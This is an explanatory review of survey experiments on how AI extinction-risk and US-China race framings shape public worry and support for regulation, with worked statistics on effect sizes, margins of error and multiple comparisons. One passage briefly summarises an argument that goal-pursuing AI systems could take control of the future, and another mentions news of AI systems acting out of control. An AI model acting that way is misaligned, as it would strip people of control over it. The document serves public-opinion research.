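# Experimental evidence on how AI fear and race framings affect public judgment

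## What are fear and race framings, and how can their effects be measured?

A framing is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes one consideration. Two framings that stress urgency are common in public argument about artificial intelligence (AI). People who want to slow or regulate AI often use a fear framing, warning that it could end human life. The race framing, used by people who want companies to build AI faster, warns that a rival country, usually China, will develop it first. Some critics say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harms AI causes today. Researchers and pollsters have presented such messages to members of the public since at least 2023. How reliable their results are depends on each study's methods.

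### Three messages

An extinction-risk appeal is a message that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The standard example is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found such severe risks hard to raise, and that the organisation wanted to show how many experts took them seriously. Agreeing with the sentence commits a person to very little, because it leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, and what anyone should do about it.

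A race framing is a message that presents AI development as a contest one's own country must win against a rival. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, used one when he called a hearing on "Winning the AI Race". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He was claiming both that there is a race and that regulation would make the United States lose it. A listener may accept one claim without the other. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri does roughly that in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), where he grants that AI raises real national security problems but concludes that they call for stronger rules.

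According to the distraction claim, talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI causes today. *Nature* made this claim in the headline of a 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial's closing lines, as quoted by the philosopher Huw Price, include "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Price thinks the editorial reckless and objects in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that people could care about both kinds of risk. A study can check whether they do.

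Fear and race framings overlap. In a September 2025 opening statement (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*), Senator Cruz called the race with China "existential to the future of the American economy and, frankly, our values". This is also a warning about survival, but the threat is to the economy and values rather than to humanity. The two messages don't always come from separate camps either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement and two years later was a witness at Cruz's hearing.

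It matters whether such messages work because politicians and companies are now using them on voters. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, described AI as a major issue of that election year. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that public opinion will influence both where AI policy should go and where it does go. Advocates would also want to know whether their warnings push people the wrong way, and people working on biased hiring software would want to know whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from their cause.

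### How a survey experiment works

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to see different messages or questions, so that differences in their answers can be attributed to the message. In a typical design, one group reads the message, while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. The treatment effect is the average answer among those who saw the message minus the control group's average.

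Assigning people to messages by lottery makes the groups alike on average in age, party, earlier worry about AI, and even traits that nobody measured. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance, as *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains in a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government. Researchers don't have to ask people's views beforehand, but many do because the earlier answers make the estimate of the message's effect more precise.

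Take an invented case. Researchers assign 600 people to read an extinction-risk appeal and 600 to a control group, then ask everyone whether they support stricter regulation of AI. In the control group 50% say yes; among those who read the appeal, 56% do. The treatment effect is 6 percentage points. Because a different draw of the lottery would have given slightly different groups, the estimate has a standard error, a measure of how far it would typically stray by chance:

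√(0.50 × 0.50 / 600 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 600) ≈ 0.029, or about 2.9 points

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5.6 points here. The estimated effect is 6 points, so the interval runs from 0.4 to 11.6 points. The message probably had some effect, but it may have been close to zero, or it may have moved more than a tenth of readers. A study with four times as many people would halve the margin.

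The 6 points are also a net figure. Six readers in every 100 may have moved toward regulation, or 10 may have moved toward it and 4 away from it. This kind of experiment measures differences between groups, so it cannot identify which people changed their minds.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. If a group's answers differ from the control group's, the cause could be the framing or simply reading about AI. Comparing groups that read different AI headlines helps show which it was.

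EGAP describes the main problems that can still affect survey experiments. Respondents who hurry may barely take in the message. Others may have encountered it long before the survey, in which case the control group has in effect been treated too, and the measured difference shrinks toward zero. This prior exposure grows every year for AI, so a null result in 2026 is weak evidence that the argument never moved anyone. Effects in a survey may also differ from those in ordinary life. EGAP cites work by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, who told people about corrupt incumbents in both a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting, and found very different effects on support for the incumbents.

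### What other kinds of evidence can show

Without a control group, researchers can try to estimate a message's effect by asking the same people before and after they hear it. In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this at a public talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke and Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage, in an event that lasted about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

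That rise is about as large as the treatment effect in the invented example, but it is much weaker evidence of persuasion. Kestin and Soares give odds of 3,734 to 1 against an even split between upward and downward moves, which addresses only chance as an explanation. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, forty answered only the first survey, so their final views are unknown. The audience had chosen to come, and 93% of those in the analysis already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares concede that people who have just heard a speaker argue for high risk may feel some pressure to report it, even anonymously. The organisers could have separated some of these explanations by assigning seats by lottery and also surveying the people who missed out. Without that comparison, the study cannot show how much of the rise came from the arguments.

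Campaigns often rely on a cheaper method, the message test, which compares messages by how people rate them or by how much they shift answers. The second kind gives much better evidence of persuasion when the firm assigns messages at random and compares support for a policy afterwards, because it is then a survey experiment. Asking people how convincing they find each message only collects their opinions about the messages. EGAP doubts that people answer accurately and truthfully when researchers ask them directly how information affects their support for a policy, and ratings are open to much the same doubt. Someone who already wants strict regulation may also give an extinction warning the highest rating even though their support has no room to increase. Ratings can help a campaign discard messages that people find confusing or absurd, but they should not be treated as a measure of which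 messages persuade most.

An ordinary poll measures what people say at one moment. Pollsters have used the extinction statement as a question, and Kestin and Soares collect the results. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The statement was the same, so the gap must come from who answered, when, and in what setting. Neither survey measured whether reading the statement changed anyone's view.

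The answer options also affect what a survey finds. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought the reverse, and 43% called the risks and benefits equal. A forced choice, meaning a question that makes people pick one of two stated positions, would have hidden that largest group.

A well-sampled poll represents the public better than many experiments do. Random sampling makes the people surveyed resemble the public, while random assignment makes the groups in an experiment resemble each other, and a study can have either without the other. Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random but recruited them through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the sample only for ideology and gender. Most studies of opinion on AI also lack random sampling. Of the 112 for which Dreksler and colleagues had the information,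 only 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments. An experiment on such a panel can correctly identify a cause but misestimate how large its effect would be in the whole country.

### What would count as an effect

A message persuades if people who saw it end up, on average, closer to the position its sender wanted than the control group does, by more than chance would explain. A claim of persuasion has to specify which belief, attitude or behaviour changed. A message can raise worry about extinction without changing support for regulation, and support for regulation may not lead people to vote or write a letter. Dreksler and colleagues warn against assuming that stated attitudes carry over into behaviour.

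A message backfires when it moves people in the direction opposite to the one intended. In the invented experiment, support for regulation would have to fall below the control group's 50%, and the margin of error for the difference between the groups would have to lie entirely below zero. A message that has no effect has failed, but it hasn't backfired. A message that people call alarmist hasn't backfired either, unless their views also move away from it. Some publications use "backfire" to describe messages that people merely disliked.

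Polarization is a widening of the gap between political groups, either in response to a message or over time. Polls repeated over the years can show that the gap widened, but only an experiment can show that a message caused it. Polarization is harder to detect than persuasion, as the same invented numbers show. Suppose half of each group are Democrats and half Republicans. In the control group, 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support regulation, compared with 65% and 47% among those who read the appeal. Support rose in both parties, the overall effect is still 6 points, and the gap between the parties grew from 10 points to 18. But each party has only 300 people per group, so the estimate of 8 points of polarization has a margin of error of about 11 points. A study big enough to detect persuasion can easily be too small to detect polarization, and a report of "no partisan difference"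 from such a study provides almost no information.

Crowding out occurs when one concern, or one style of argument, leaves less room for another. To test whether this happens to present harms, researchers can compare whether people who read about extinction express less concern about problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses than a control group does. If people rate each concern separately, all the ratings can rise together, but if they rank the concerns, another must fall whenever extinction rises, even for someone who cares more about everything than before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that surveys of individuals leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, where much of any distraction may occur.

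There is no agreed measure of whether a message crowds out careful thought. A reasonable test would check whether people who saw an urgent message give fewer or poorer reasons than the control group, recall less of the evidence, or respond as favorably to a weak argument as to a strong one. A change of mind doesn't show whether careful thought was crowded out, since good arguments change minds too. Confidence is also a poor guide. At the Harvard talk, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become surer of them. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity, but it is equally consistent with the audience having stopped looking for objections.

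### Guarding against chance findings

Researchers who measure many outcomes will find some effects by chance. They usually guard against this with the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. In the invented experiment it is about 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. With that limit, a single test of a message with no effect has a one in twenty chance of producing a false alarm. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, a figure that Colorado State University's *Multiple comparisons* also uses. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they could have expected three or four "significant" results even if none of their headlines had any effect.

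An adjusted P value is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The simplest correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests, so the 0.04 above would become 0.20 if it were one of five outcomes. Strict methods like this one limit the chance of getting any false positives across all the tests. Looser methods limit the share of false positives among the findings declared significant, and they miss fewer true effects.

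Either way, the correction must count every test the researchers ran, including those they left out of the write-up, according to a University of Texas at Austin guide to common statistical mistakes. Readers can rarely check that count, which is one reason researchers preregister studies by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. A team that has done this cannot try twenty outcomes and present the one that worked as its original question, though it can still ask a bad question. After their first study, Hoes and Gilardi decided that their main measure, AI's "capability" to cause harm, mixed up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be. They measured the two separately in the next study and documented the change in a new plan.

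In Hoes and Gilardi's second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of AI's immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which looks like crowding out. The correction raised the P value from one that rounds to 0.00 to 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. That margin is too small to settle the question, and their third study was a better check. Among its 4,800 new participants, those who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, with an adjusted P value of 0.67.

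## Do warnings of extinction raise concern, and does concern become support for regulation?

People who publish warnings about extinction from AI usually want action, such as a new regulator or a pause in development. To help bring that about, a warning must make readers think the danger is greater than they had thought, and that change must lead them to support a policy. Most studies find that readers' estimates of the danger do rise, at least when measured minutes after reading. There is less evidence that support for policy rises as a result, and in several studies one changed without the other.

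### A warning in three tones

Johanna Roniger tested both steps in a survey experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, and had put the results online by January 2024. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written. Each article explained that AI is advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse them or because people lose control of them. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article put more weight on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

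The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Only 9% of the fear article's readers called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", the top answer on a seven-point scale, but that compares with 2% of the control group. The share calling it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. If each group had about 300 people, the 7-point difference in "extremely high" answers has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

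Roniger then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Support was highest among people who had read the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly from one another, so her data don't show that hope persuades better than fear. They tentatively suggest that the extra alarm from the fear article produced little or no extra support for a regulator. On a yes-or-no question with opinion split near the middle, the difference between two groups of 300 has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a study of that size would usually miss a real gap of 5.

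The hope article raised perceived risk least but did at least as well at building support for regulation. Roniger attributes this to credibility and perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, but readers found the fear article less credible, and the hope article did better on perceived efficacy. These disadvantages may have offset the support the fear article gained by alarming readers. Theories of fear appeals predict much the same pattern.

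Her experiment can't confirm that explanation, because it randomized only which article people read, not what they felt or believed. People who already wanted a regulator may have been quicker to say that one would work, in which case their support produced the belief. The hope article also told readers what people are doing to reduce the risk, so its content may have mattered as much as its tone. If fear and perceived efficacy each add support, the mixed article should have produced the most, since it offered both a threat and a remedy, but it did not. The differences are uncertain enough, though, that the order of the three articles could be due to chance.

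The fear article did have the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was higher among fearful readers, women and older people, and lower among hopeful readers. The results for a pause and a regulator may differ because a pause makes sense to anyone who thinks the danger is real, while an agency appeals mainly to people who expect agencies to do their job. Roniger didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the experiment has different implications for people campaigning for a pause than for those campaigning for a regulator.

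She also asked whether people intended to find out more about AI's risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Readers of the fear and hope articles had stronger intentions than the control group, though the effects were fairly small. Any strong emotion, whether fearful or hopeful, seemed to strengthen these intentions.

Roniger openly says that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analysis. It was her first study of this kind, and she completed it in one summer with a grant from Lightspeed Grants. She describes at least ten outcomes, and the four groups make six possible pairs, so about 60 comparisons were possible, enough to produce about three false positives by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the rise in perceived risk, which appeared on every measure of existential risk she used, but a much better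 one for the small effects on intentions.

### How far do estimates of the danger move?

For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis asked 500 American and Dutch adults to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, before and after they saw news articles or videos about that danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by more than articles did. Georgiadis recruited the participants through Prolific and ran the study in December 2022 for the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know more about existential risks.

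Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause extinction. After reading the article or watching the video, an average of 40% either mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list. The scoring method grouped people who moved AI down with those who hadn't changed their ranking, so the results don't show how many ranked AI lower afterward.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* (2023) repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items. The average extinction estimate rose after every item, by 4 to 11 points. The largest rise followed a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for shutting AI development down. Concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, with the smallest increases after the two Fox News items. Participants also trusted Fox News less than the other outlets, and the Observatory suggests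 that trusted sources persuade better. But each item had different content and only 50 viewers or readers, and the Fox News video raised the average extinction estimate about as much as the item from *The Economist*, which participants trusted far more.

Neither study had a control group, so, as at the Harvard talk, some of the rise may reflect pressure to give the expected answer.

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* (2025) reports that 79% of 100 people became more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with one of four short texts, and that 81% became more supportive of federal regulation. This is weak evidence that the texts were persuasive, because Wilson didn't measure people's views beforehand and instead asked them whether the reading had affected their views. He offered three answers for more concern (slightly, moderately or much more) and only one for less.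 Twenty of the 100 were his friends and family.

Wilson assigned the four texts at random, so he could compare them. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average scores, and an explanation of why AI systems might seek power had the lowest for concern, but the differences were well within what chance would produce (P = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). He also interprets a "medium" effect size as the impact of reading, but the statistic he used, Cohen's f, measures how much the four groups differed from each other and can't show how much reading any of the texts changed people.

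Estimates moved much less when Katja Grace and Nathan Young gave Americans a single written argument, as Grace describes in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). The arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which lays out each one in a few short steps. One is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and will make them competent enough to take control of the future. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

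In the main round of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 points. If the 175 or so people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 or 7 times in 100, so it is doubtful that the arguments had any effect.

Grace and Young also included a dummy argument. They introduced it as a reason that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, but overall the responses to it looked much like the responses to the real arguments. Grace considers this evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. It also suggests that some of the change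 in any before-and-after study comes from asking people the same question twice.

The appeal to expert opinion raised estimates least, although campaigners often rely on it. One reader of the results suggested that the experts' figure gave many participants a reason to worry less. The argument gave 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking is too noisy to use for choosing a campaign message.

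In an earlier round, Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of those 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them, and those who lowered them often still called the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, more participants raised their estimates than lowered them. This compares separate rounds of a survey they describe as "small and scrappy", so other differences may have contributed, but a 21-to-7 split is hard to attribute to chance. Most other studies of extinction warnings show people the warning alone, so their results indicate how people react to the first article they read but are a poor guide to how they react during a debate.

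The studies that asked for a numerical estimate can be put side by side, with the Harvard event from March 2026 included for comparison:

| What people saw | Number of people | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| News articles and videos, US and Netherlands, December 2022 | 500 | +6.8 points |
| Seven news items, US, April 2023 | 350 | +4 to +11 points, depending on the item |
| One short written argument, US, 2024 | about 500 | +1.3 points |
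| An hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard, March 2026 | 89 | +6.4 points |

All four are before-and-after changes without a control group that saw no message. The questions also differed, since the Observatory asked only about extinction within a century, while the other two surveys included disempowerment. The smallest change followed the shortest message, and in the Observatory's data longer articles tended to go with larger effects. This would fit the idea that people need some time to consider the risk, but a journalist's article also differs from a bare list of premises in its style, the authority of its outlet and how vividly it describes the danger.

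### Do vivid stories raise concern more?

Tabi Ward and colleagues tested the effect of vividness on 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, recruited through Prolific. The researchers wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story came in two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern about AI risks rose after every story, and more so after the stories about individuals.

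Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness. According to their text, readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, but according to a chart caption, they found them less vivid. The reported results support the text. Switching from an individual victim to statistics lowered concern by 0.06 points, and vividness accounted for 0.04 of that drop. That 0.04 drop is the switch's effect on vividness multiplied by vividness's effect on concern. If the caption were right and the switch made the stories more vivid, vividness would have to reduce concern, which is the opposite of what the team concludes. The caption also numbers the two kinds of story differently from the analysis, so someone may have reversed the labels while making the chart.

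Either way the difference is tiny, since 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range of a five-point scale. The comparison between versions was randomized, but the general rise in concern is another before-and-after result, and the team didn't measure support for any policy. None of the stories described extinction. The most compelling one was still hypothetical, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had helped to design, so a story can make a harm vivid even if it hasn't happened.

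### Does concern become support for regulation?

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran the largest of the experiments that measured both concern and support for regulation, with funding from Georgia State University. In May 2024 they assigned Americans to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, a parallel article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. They preregistered their hypotheses and matched the sample to the census on characteristics such as age, gender and race. The article on risks covered jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. It warned of errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance, which are much more everyday risks than extinction.

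All answers were on scales from 1 to 7. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on those five areas by 0.80 points (about 13% of the scale's range) and lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 (about 11%). It raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points (about 3.5%; P = 0.008), roughly a quarter of the shift in the expectations that were supposed to drive demand for regulation.

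The article on benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and raised support for development by 0.24. The researchers had predicted that it would also reduce the importance people gave to regulation, but it did not do so significantly. Evidently, people can become more optimistic about AI without wanting less regulation. It may also be that most people already rated regulation as very important before reading anything, so the article on risks had little room to raise these ratings.

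The article on risks also had effects a campaigner might not want. It made readers 0.22 points less confident that science can overcome problems and 0.31 points more inclined to agree that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact effect sizes. First, the researchers removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. Impatient people therefore stayed in the control group but were removed from the other two, which undoes some of the balance that random assignment creates. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two with 829 and 877, although the researchers may have planned for a larger control group. Second, they report identical figures for support for AI development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which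 could be a coincidence but looks like a copying error.

In an earlier experiment, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some people a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message. Palm and colleagues think their own effects were larger because a full article gives readers several detailed reasons at once, but this also makes it impossible to tell which reasons caused the effects.

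*Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2023) appears to show a considerable rise in support for a pause after people saw a news item. In its April 2023 data, the share saying that AI laboratories should pause training more powerful systems for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share wanting the government to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't act rose from 22% to 35%.

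But several of the news items argued for a pause. Support for a pause by laboratories was highest, at 54% each, after the CNN item on why AI experiments "must be paused" and the CNBC item on why AI needed a six-month pause. Viewers may have been responding to the case for that policy rather than to a greater fear of extinction. Results for the two Fox News items fit this reading. One was an article in which a leading AI researcher said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and the other was a video on the White House's response to concerns about AI. Concern and extinction estimates rose after both, but support for a laboratory pause fell after one of them. With 50 people per item, that single result is weak evidence, but it agrees with Roniger's finding that an article describing ways to reduce the risk did at least as well at building support for regulation as one that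 described only the risk.

Even before people read a warning, their estimates of the danger from AI can differ widely from how much they worry about it day to day. Wilson cites a 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Wilson takes this to mean that people haven't grasped the implications of their own beliefs. It may equally mean that the probabilities people give in surveys are often loose guesses, which would help explain why warnings change them so easily but change little else.

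Party loyalties and trust further complicate the step from concern to policy. Roniger notes that Republicans already saw more risk from AI than other people did but were less supportive of regulating it. A stronger warning gives someone who expects federal agencies to fail no reason to want another one. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses 2023 survey answers from 1,099 Americans to examine whether perceived risk and trust in government, AI companies and the technology itself predict support for slowing AI or banning some advanced kinds. Such an analysis can show only associations, because a person who distrusts technology companies may both see more danger and want more regulation without either opinion having caused the other.

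### Have newer studies changed the picture?

Nearly all of this evidence dates from between December 2022 and 2024, when most people had heard far less about AI. The more recent experiments also found that warnings raise concern. Headlines about extinction raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 study, which was much larger than Roniger's. That study did not repeat her comparison of fear with hope, so her dissertation is still the only evidence for her most interesting result, on what changes support for a regulator.

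The newest evidence is discouraging for appeals that try to turn concern about extinction into action. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who wants stronger AI rules, reports the main results. Human extinction scored lowest on an index of willingness to act, with 14 compared with 100 for environmental harms. The index compares harms with one another, so a low score doesn't mean that reading about extinction made people less willing to act than reading nothing would have. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but that figure combines people who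 read about different harms.

Meanwhile, the idea that AI could cause human extinction has become much more familiar. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026), the share of Americans on Prolific who named AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. If the last two surveys each had 300 participants, the 10-point rise between them has a margin of error of about 7 points. The Observatory thinks faster AI progress and heavy media coverage of AI systems acting out of control may explain the rise, but the polls alone can't confirm that.

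Awareness of the danger may have risen while worry about it fell. The 2026 essay also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The surveys differ in their questions, countries and samples, so they don't contradict each other. People can also learn of a danger, and name it when a pollster asks, while worrying about it less than they used to.

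## Does urgency itself move people, or put them off?

Political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University gave people similar forecasts with different dates. This came closer to isolating the effect of urgency than comparing warnings that also differ in tone, length and content. If urgency persuades, an early date should worry people more than a late one.

### Does an earlier date cause more alarm?

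In March 2024 Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three short texts. In each text, experts predicted that AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The three texts dated the arrival of this "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060, while the control group received no date. All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

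Forecasts with earlier dates generally produced no detectable increase in concern about job loss or support for any of these policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, those groups were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views did not change.

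UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but also that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Both statements can be true if the rise in worry among people given earlier dates was small enough to be due to chance. People who read about rapid progress also expected automation somewhat sooner, though not by enough for the researchers to call it meaningful.

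These results don't show that 2060 is the most alarming date. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly misses significance, even if the two barely differ from each other. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. The margin of error for a difference between two groups would then be about 5.6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split. The experiment could have missed a small effect of urgency, but probably not a large one.

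Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. In March 2024, anyone who accepted the 2026 forecast had to believe that AI could replace nurses and teachers in less than three years. An earlier date may make a threat both more pressing and harder to believe, and these effects may cancel out. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. A date that sounded far-fetched in 2024 may sound more plausible now.

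Another possibility is that readers already expected an early date. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a survey of Americans in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was two years away. People who expected it that soon would have learned little from the 2026 text. But the 2060 text should have reassured them, and it raised worry instead. Someone aged 45 at the time of the survey would be 81 in 2060, so at least some of that worry was probably a general reaction to reading about AI and jobs rather than concern about the reader's own career.

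Worry about jobs may also have had little room to grow. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about how AI and automation will affect the labour market. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", but that describes their result without explaining it. In three earlier experiments by Zhang, which Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarizes, making people more aware of automation also did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. The lack of change in policy support is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one sample.

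The theory behind the experiment also has a problem. Construal-level theory holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a nearer danger should feel more real. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask (2026) tested the theory's basic claims on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers vary). Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 on how abstractly people thought, compared with 0.92 in the original study. If moving an event closer barely changes how people think about it, there is less reason to expect a date alone to change how much they worry.

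### Why would a frightening message work?

Health campaign researchers have been testing fear for much longer. They call a message that tries to frighten people into following a recommendation a fear appeal. According to one of the main theories, the extended parallel process model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If they feel threatened, they then ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both act to reduce the danger. The others try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message exaggerates.

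An extinction-risk appeal might end by asking the reader to write to her legislator. She may accept that nothing could be more severe and that she would die too. She knows how to write a letter but doubts that it would restrain companies in several countries. According to the theory, making the danger more vivid will not help, because she doubts that the letter would work, and she is likely to stop reading about AI.

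*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, combined results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If people's views follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would raise agreement with a proposal from 50% to about 61%.

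| Fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data | Average effect (d) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement that the response works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
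| Tested on the general population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

The general-population figure is the most relevant to a public campaign. An effect of 0.14 would raise agreement from 50% to about 56%, though the interval extends down to zero. Most of the evidence comes from students and concerns health, where the recommended action is often a step such as vaccination or screening. About 80% of the samples answered within a day of seeing the message, so the averages mostly describe short-term effects.

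Making a moderately frightening message more frightening seems neither to increase nor to reduce its effect, although the interval is wide enough to allow for a noticeable change in either direction.

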